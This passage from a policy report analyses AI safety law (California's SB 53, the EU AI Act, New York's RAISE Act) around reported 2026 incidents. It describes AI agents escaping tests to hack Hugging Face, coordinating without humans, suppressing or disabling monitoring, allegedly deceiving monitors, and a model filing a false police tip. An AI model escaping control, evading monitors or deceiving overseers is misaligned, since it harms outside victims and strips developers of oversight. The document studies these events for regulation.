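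When xAI rewrote its framework to comply with the law, it kept some of the wording that outside readers had criticised. In February 2025 the company had promised to let outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of what it publishes, and Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores. The December document repeats that sentence almost word for word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also criticised xAI for not specifying what would follow if a model crossed a threshold. Seven months later the institute's panel made much the same criticism and lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F. Meta's record is more encouraging. It published more detail on how it identifies risks and moved from sixth place to fourth.

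SB 53 gave readers of the frameworks somewhere to take a complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project compared OpenAI's conduct with its published framework and accused the company of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). Before the law took effect in January, the same accusation could have led only to bad publicity.

Legal force may also make companies promise less. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its Responsible Scaling Policy, and says the framework defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. Gallagher's group campaigns for stricter rules, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the policy more comprehensive. They therefore scored the policy, which is voluntary, and it received the best score in their study.

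### Fine print, restaurant grades and toxic chemicals

Research on disclosure in other fields gives some idea of what to expect. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure rarely works because lawmakers have to demand the right information, companies have to present it well, and readers have to notice, understand and use it. These things usually don't all happen. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

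That finding is less damaging to AI frameworks than it looks, because a handful of specialists can read them for everyone else. But the specialists have to condense a long document into something a busy person can use, and each shortcut loses information. For example, few people who see a grade of C+ will ask how the panel weighted it.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of disclosure that works. From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County displayed a card with a letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hygiene scores rose, diners began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

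The last of those results has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, used better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. Illness then also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading. Diners may still have used the cards, but the evidence that the cards kept people out of hospital is weak.

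Even the original result would apply poorly to AI. The grade came from a county inspector, and SB 53 provides no inspector to grade developers. Diners who ignored the grade also risked getting sick themselves, whereas a customer who picks the less careful AI developer is hardly more exposed to an AI-assisted epidemic than anyone else. Customers therefore have little selfish reason to choose the safer company. Staff with strong views about safety, and legislators, seem more likely to act on what the readers find.

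A better precedent may be the pollution-prevention laws of the 1990s, including the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those in 14 states that required pollution-prevention planning with those elsewhere. Plants in the 14 states cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more, although the effect faded after about six years. The plans were secret in Massachusetts, so public pressure can hardly explain an improvement there. More likely, managers who had to look for waste found some that was worth removing.

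SB 53 could work the same way even if nobody read the frameworks, but probably with a smaller effect. The leading developers were already planning before the law required it, so the law can add less. A factory that uses fewer chemicals often saves money, whereas a developer that delays a release for more tests usually loses it. Bennear could also measure the result because large plants report the weight of their toxic releases to the federal government each year, but there is no comparable figure for catastrophic risk.

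| Condition | Restaurant grades | Pollution planning | AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone independent produces the information | Yes, a county inspector | No, the plant | No, the developer |
| Readers can understand it | Yes, anyone | Often nobody outside could see the plans | Yes, a few specialists |
| Readers can compare companies | Yes, by letter | Yes, by reported releases | Partly; they cover the same subjects but use different tests |
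| Readers have a personal reason to act | Yes, diners | Some, people living nearby | Little for customers, more for staff and legislators |
| Someone can measure whether harm falls | Yes, though the evidence is disputed | Yes, from yearly reports | No |

Comparability would be the easiest missing condition to supply. A state could require every large developer to run the same tests and report the results in the same format. People who already read the frameworks could then compare the models as well as the developers' promises. Someone with enough technical knowledge would have to keep the tests up to date.

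## The law in use: GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by skipping a step in its published framework. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the document. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which raised the more basic question of whether SB 53 required a developer to report such an event.

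### A condition in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The rating meant OpenAI thought the model was good enough at coding to help someone do serious damage by hacking, especially if they automated it or used it at scale.

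According to Nolan, the framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The safeguards should keep the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

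OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said Midas had misread it. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability and so could be released without the safeguards.

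The two readings require different evidence. On the Midas Project's reading, a court would need to know whether OpenAI had given the model a high rating, which Altman had announced, and whether the safeguards were running, which OpenAI's records should show. On OpenAI's reading, the court would also need to know how long the model can work alone. Similarly, a building code that requires sprinklers in any building over ten storeys is easy to apply, because anyone can count storeys. If the code requires them only in tall buildings that are also prone to fire, somebody has to assess the fire risk. Under SB 53, the developer initially makes the comparable assessment of its own model.

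OpenAI's evidence on autonomy came from what it called "proxy evaluations", which test something easier to measure in the hope that it tracks the ability in question. Its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the result. The company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still working on better tests. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not show the ability was absent, since its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the new model had the ability, because a model can lead its rivals and still fall short of whatever level OpenAI had in mind.

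So a group with no experience of training frontier models took only days to find an apparent mismatch between OpenAI's promise and its release. OpenAI had a strong position in the argument that followed, because it had written the condition, could say what it meant, and had run the tests that decided whether the model met it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". But only a court can impose his reading on OpenAI, and only if the Attorney General sues.

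### When a clarification is a change

The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. SB 53 has no category for clarifications. If OpenAI's safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, the company had nothing more to publish. If the report narrowed the duty, the change was probably material, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning all along, but by its own account the framework did not make that plain. Another developer could deliberately exploit the same gap. If it found during testing that a condition was inconvenient, it could announce on release day that the condition had never applied.

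Acting in good faith would not necessarily protect a company that did this. The act's good-faith exception applies to its ban on misleading statements, not to its penalty for failing to comply with a framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken the law even if it honestly believed its own reading. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, however, and a judge might treat an honest mistake as less severe. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Applying that principle to frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly, but SB 53 leaves the question open.

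The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

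### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

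OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July. Over the following months, other cases became public, some of which had happened before the attack and some of which involved other developers. The state alleges that OpenAI's models had already accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. A private lawsuit, discussed below, cites reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

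Reuters reports that companies often disclosed these events weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. An incident-reporting law seems meant for cases like these. In its findings, the Legislature called timely reporting to the government "essential" for making public authorities aware of emerging risks. Whether SB 53 required a report depends on how it defines a critical safety incident.

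### Four definitions of a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognises four kinds.

**Tampering with or theft of model weights.** Accessing, changing or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation counts if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents broke into a company that stores models, but the public accounts of the attack describe no injuries, so this definition almost certainly does not apply. The injury condition makes the definition narrow. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until it led to death or injury.

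SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider version, which also counts damage to property. But that version only helps determine which employees the law protects. It doesn't add to what the company must report.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The attack resembles the conduct that the act associates with catastrophe, since agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But on the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when a single incident passes the act's threshold for casualties or property damage. No public estimate puts the damage at Hugging Face anywhere near the $1 billion threshold for property damage. A developer also doesn't have to add incidents together. If its agents caused 80 unrelated incidents that each did $100 million of damage, none would reach the threshold, even though the total would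 be $8 billion.

The definition covering **loss of control that causes death or injury** does not apply to the attack either, because OpenAI lost control of its agents but no one was killed or injured. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the reporting duty as applying when loss of control leads to "injuries or damages", but this definition mentions only death and bodily injury.

The remaining definition requires no physical harm. It applies when a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's duty to report the attack therefore probably depended on these three conditions.

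An agent can leave a test environment through a weak point in the network without deceiving anyone. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", in a passage of the complaint quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), but that passage is about OpenAI's models in general. To apply the definition to the attack, somebody would have to find a point in the agents' records where they misled the people or programs watching them.

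The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably does not apply, because the agents' test was a test of hacking ability. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test partly measures the ability to get around controls. That reply seems weak for an attack on a company outside the test, since the controls that failed were meant to keep the test contained.

The question about catastrophic risk is the hardest. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". These statements support the claim that the attack revealed a greater danger, but the act sets no threshold for how large an increase is material. Suppose that, after studying the attack, OpenAI's engineers raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a billion-dollar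 incident from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The estimated risk would have tripled but still be small, and two honest experts could disagree about whether the law required a report.

These are technical judgments, and the developer makes them first, using records that only it has. A coroner or an accountant could apply most of the other three definitions. As the Legislature wrote the law, the only definition that can cover a danger before anyone gets hurt depends heavily on the developer's expertise.

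That definition also works only if the company notices the deception. The 15 days run from discovery, so they never start if the agent deceives its developer successfully. In July, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. A company with poor monitoring will find fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

The table applies the definitions to events that OpenAI or the state has described, and to two imaginary ones.

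| Event | Death or injury | Would SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face | None publicly reported | Only if they deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Models access non-public Australian government data, as California alleges | None publicly reported | Only under the same conditions |
| Agents inside OpenAI suppress alerts or disable monitoring | None publicly reported | Quite possibly, if they did so by deception and the added risk was material |
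| Imaginary: a spy copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Probably not |
| Imaginary: an escaped frontier model disrupts a hospital and a patient is injured | Yes | Yes |

In early October, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This case is the best fit because it involves the developer's own monitoring and agents in internal use. Even so, an agent that openly disables monitoring may not have deceived anyone.

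One argument for narrow definitions is that a duty to report every odd thing an agent does could overwhelm the staff of Cal OES, which also handles fires and earthquakes. The same private lawsuit says several companies were reportedly investigating hundreds and then thousands of attacks and losses of control. But a broader definition could still exclude minor faults. For example, a rule that covered any unauthorised access to an outsider's computer would be easy for officials to understand and would leave out failures that stayed within the test.

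### Whether OpenAI filed a report

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the attack to Cal OES. If the attack qualified and OpenAI had recognised that by the day of its announcement, it had to report the attack by 5 August at the latest. The separate 24-hour deadline for imminent risks of death or serious injury would be hard to apply here.

Incident reports are secret because the act exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and aggregated. The Legislature might learn from it that developers filed five reports, for example, but not whether any came from OpenAI. Cal OES or the Attorney General may also pass individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

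Even a filed report need not contain much. The form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. It need not cover the agents' records or why the safeguards failed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have used the same system. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Here the victim knew about the attack before the developer did, which is a good reason to take victims' reports just as seriously.

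The state did get some information from OpenAI, though not through an incident report to Cal OES. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office, which is investigating the company, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

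The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. If agents lost control 80 times in 10,000 test runs, the rate was 1 in 125, but in 10 million runs it would be 1 in 125,000. An official would also need to know how many of the 80 incidents reached computers outside the company and how long each lasted. A common reporting format could have required these facts from the start.

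Other states had less to rely on. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### California sues OpenAI

According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, though IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. Neither of his two claims has been tested in court.

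The unfair competition claim is based on a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. In the public nuisance claim, Bonta argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to intrusions, and that the potential harm outweighs any social value in testing that way. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

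A judge with no technical training could decide much of the claim about misleading statements. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and then learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim, most people can see the problem. Documents and witnesses would have to show exactly what the company promised and what its staff knew at the time.

Other allegations take more technical knowledge to judge. Bonta says that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during experiments and training. Testers can have a good reason to do this. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may refuse the test, and the developer will then underestimate what the model can do once somebody gets past the refusals. But removing the refusals makes the barrier around the test more important. A court would have to decide which protections OpenAI had good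 reason to remove and which it should have kept, and people who have run such tests would be useful witnesses.

Foreseeability is probably the main factual dispute. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", since OpenAI knew that its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, and had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers have found. The reply is somewhat persuasive if it means that no developer yet knew how to contain such agents, but less so if several developers knew about the problem and kept running the tests. OpenAI could also have known that agents might escape without knowing that this barrier would fail, and it holds most of the evidence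 about the barrier.

The state says it has had trouble getting that evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the allegation is true, even a prosecutor with subpoena power struggled to learn what had happened. SB 53 would not have helped much, because it gives officials no general power to inspect a developer's test records.

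### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the main news accounts do not mention a separate claim under SB 53.

The state could still use SB 53 indirectly. The ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as unfair competition. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, for example by failing to follow its own framework, and that the violation was also an unlawful business practice. SB 53 permits this because its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A case whose caption cites only the unfair competition law could include this argument. But the Los Angeles Times describes the case as one about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, which suggests that the state does not mainly rely on SB 53.

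The older laws suit this attack better in several ways. SB 53 does not prohibit developers from letting their agents break into other people's computers. Its ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with frameworks, while the unfair competition law covers misleading business practices much more broadly. SB 53 also does not bind OpenAI to an internal policy it never published as part of its framework, but breaking that policy could still help show that the company's public assurances were misleading.

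The remedies also differ. SB 53's enforcement section provides for fines but doesn't mention court orders to change how a company works. The state is seeking such orders in the November suit, along with the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, those penalties would total $400,000, less than half the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements or people misled. The court orders and the loss of profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

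OpenAI may have further obligations to California under a 2025 agreement. According to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta and other officials approved the company's corporate restructuring that year in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Such an agreement can be stricter than SB 53, but it binds only the company that signed it.

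### What a court could order

Reuters reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop violating the law and to develop and test its models safely. A judge who grants that request has to decide what "safely" means, a judgment SB 53 leaves to developers.

A court order could forbid OpenAI's agents to enter computers without the owner's permission, but the court could punish a breach only after another intrusion. The order could instead require particular measures, such as having a person watch every hacking test. The judge would then need good technical advice, and the measures might be out of date before the appeals were over. Or the order could require OpenAI to write and follow a containment plan, but somebody would have to tell the judge whether the plan was good enough.

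A group of private organisations wants a court to go further. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, but the older Unfair Competition Law may let private plaintiffs sue.

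Their evidence comes partly from the companies' own statements. They cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic incident. Plaintiffs can use such statements in court without any experience of building models. But this may lead companies to disclose less. An executive who expects plaintiffs to quote his estimate of a disaster has a reason not to publish the next one, and SB 53 would not necessarily require him to.

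In mid-November, IBTimes UK reported that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law or created a nuisance. On 22 November, Bonta defended his suit in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What OpenAI asked California to add

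OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack, its global affairs team used a LinkedIn post to propose the monitoring and security amendments described earlier. These would require developers to watch for models accessing confidential information as well as for break-ins. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said it aimed to raise "the safety and security bar across the industry".

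The proposal addresses a real weakness, because OpenAI's existing monitoring did not alert the company to the attack in time. A legislator who has never trained a model could write a duty to monitor, but deciding how much monitoring is enough is difficult. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A company could satisfy a bare duty to monitor with a program that misses most escapes, or one that the agents can turn off. The law could require the monitoring system to run where the agents cannot reach it, which an ordinary security engineer could check. Checking whether the system would recognise a new kind of attack is harder, and someone would have to stage attacks to test it.

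OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work", used meaningful amounts of computing power, and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rules like these could create a "moat" around established companies, since smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier when it opposed state requirements, telling Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs the way large firms can.

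The objection depends on whom the new duties would cover. If they applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53 does, they would place little direct burden on start-ups. But a small company's agents can also escape, and the developer's revenue makes no difference to a victim. Kimura thought the proposal could favour OpenAI and still be necessary.

OpenAI's requests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports them, would make developers look harder for incidents without changing which ones they must report. Better monitoring might have revealed the attack on the first day, but OpenAI could still have concluded that it did not have to report it. In September the company voluntarily went further. Reuters reports that, in its new framework for disclosing such incidents, OpenAI promises to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The Legislature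 could make that promise a legal duty for every large developer, much as it did with the companies' safety plans in 2025. It would need to specify which events count, and could sensibly start with unauthorised access to somebody else's computer.

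## Laws under which an official judges whether safeguards are adequate

California can fine a large developer for ignoring its safety plan, but no state official can reject the plan for being too weak. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives this kind of power to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission can question a developer about its safeguards, test the model, and in an extreme case order the model off the European market. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar rule in 2025, which barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law is much closer to California's.

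### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers (which it calls "providers") of general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, as SB 53 does, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

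The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out these duties in detail. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Marta Ziosi, who also worked on the Carnegie report; and Markus Anderljung, who also worked on *From Principles to Rules*.

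The Code is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and notes that Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, and can expect more requests for information than the signatories. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the Commission could find a signatory's safeguards inadequate even if the company had followed the Code fully.

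### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

As in California, the developer makes the first decision. It writes a framework that defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, usually based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The framework states which safeguards each tier requires and how the developer will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is not acceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

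Suppose a developer decides that a model may raise an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure by no more than 10 percentage points. With a safety margin of 3 points, it will release the model if the measured increase is below 7. It runs a trial in which 16 of 100 amateurs succeed with the model's help and 10 of another 100 succeed without it. The measured increase is 6 points, so the developer declares the risk acceptable. The standard error of that figure is:

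√(0.16 × 0.84 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.047

The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about −3 to +15 points, and the true increase could easily be above the limit of 10. Any official who knows statistics can see that a 3-point margin is too small for a trial of this size. An official needs more experience with models to judge whether the amateurs got the best possible help from this one. Whether the limit should have been 10 points or 2 depends on how much risk is acceptable.

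SB 53 lets a developer publish a summary of its results, whereas the Code requires a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks. The developer must also send the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. It must update the reports on its leading models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement model is about to appear.

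A company can still start selling a model before any official has read the case for its safety, so this is not a licensing system. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and has an interim version.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Joel Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. It can first demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply or add safeguards.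 In the most extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The company can avoid a formal decision by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Fines on this scale could plausibly change when a company releases a model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

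The Code's rules on incidents are also stricter. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that the model was involved, so reporting still depends on the company noticing the incident. This applies even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. The attack on Hugging Face would fit that description much more easily than it fits SB 53's definitions. After the first report, the company must investigate and send an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed.

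### The first requests for information

The AI Office used the first of its powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a later legal summary, describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The summary dates the requests 29 August, which must be too late because Borak had already reported them.

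In October the Commission turned to investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), in an account of the Euronews report, says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. SB 53 gives no one in California a comparable role in judging companies' evidence.

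The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that she wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, and how the companies had corrected their practices (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). By late November, it appeared to have taken no action beyond asking questions.

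There is also a dispute over whether the Act covers the attacks at all. Constantin reports that some lawyers think its research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but could not object beforehand to a badly sealed test. A European official may therefore have the power to judge safeguards but be unable to use it on the tests where these agents escaped. SB 53 is broader in one respect, because it requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

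### Who does the judging

Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July, the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). These figures don't show how many of the staff have trained a large model.

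The office gets much of its other expertise from universities and contractors. It can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, including Bengio, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. According to the European Commission, the office has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating agents. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on companies' accounts of their models.

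If ten companies each release three important models a year, and 20 members of the safety unit work only on the reports, each report gets eight months of one person's work. That is probably enough time to read the report critically and repeat a few tests, but it is not enough to rebuild a developer's whole testing programme. In May, Christoph called the office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and cited a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

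A cybersecurity background suits some of this work well, since several of the summer's failures were in network security. It helps less in judging whether a virology test was hard enough, and the AI Office would need a virologist for that. The office also has an advantage over any builder, because it receives unredacted frameworks and detailed reports from every signatory with a model in this class, while each developer sees the inside of only its own programme. After a few years of comparing them, its staff might know more about good practice than any single company does.

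An official's judgment of whether safeguards are adequate depends on the accuracy of the companies' reports. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### New York's RAISE Act

Unlike SB 53, New York's original bar on release would not have let a developer comply by truthfully describing a serious danger it had found in its model and then releasing the model anyway. Someone outside the company, probably a judge hearing a case brought by the Attorney General, would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable.

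Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She wrote in a memo that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memo and reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Her criticism is partly justified, because the word "unreasonable" gives developers little guidance on how many tests to run or what result would be too dangerous.

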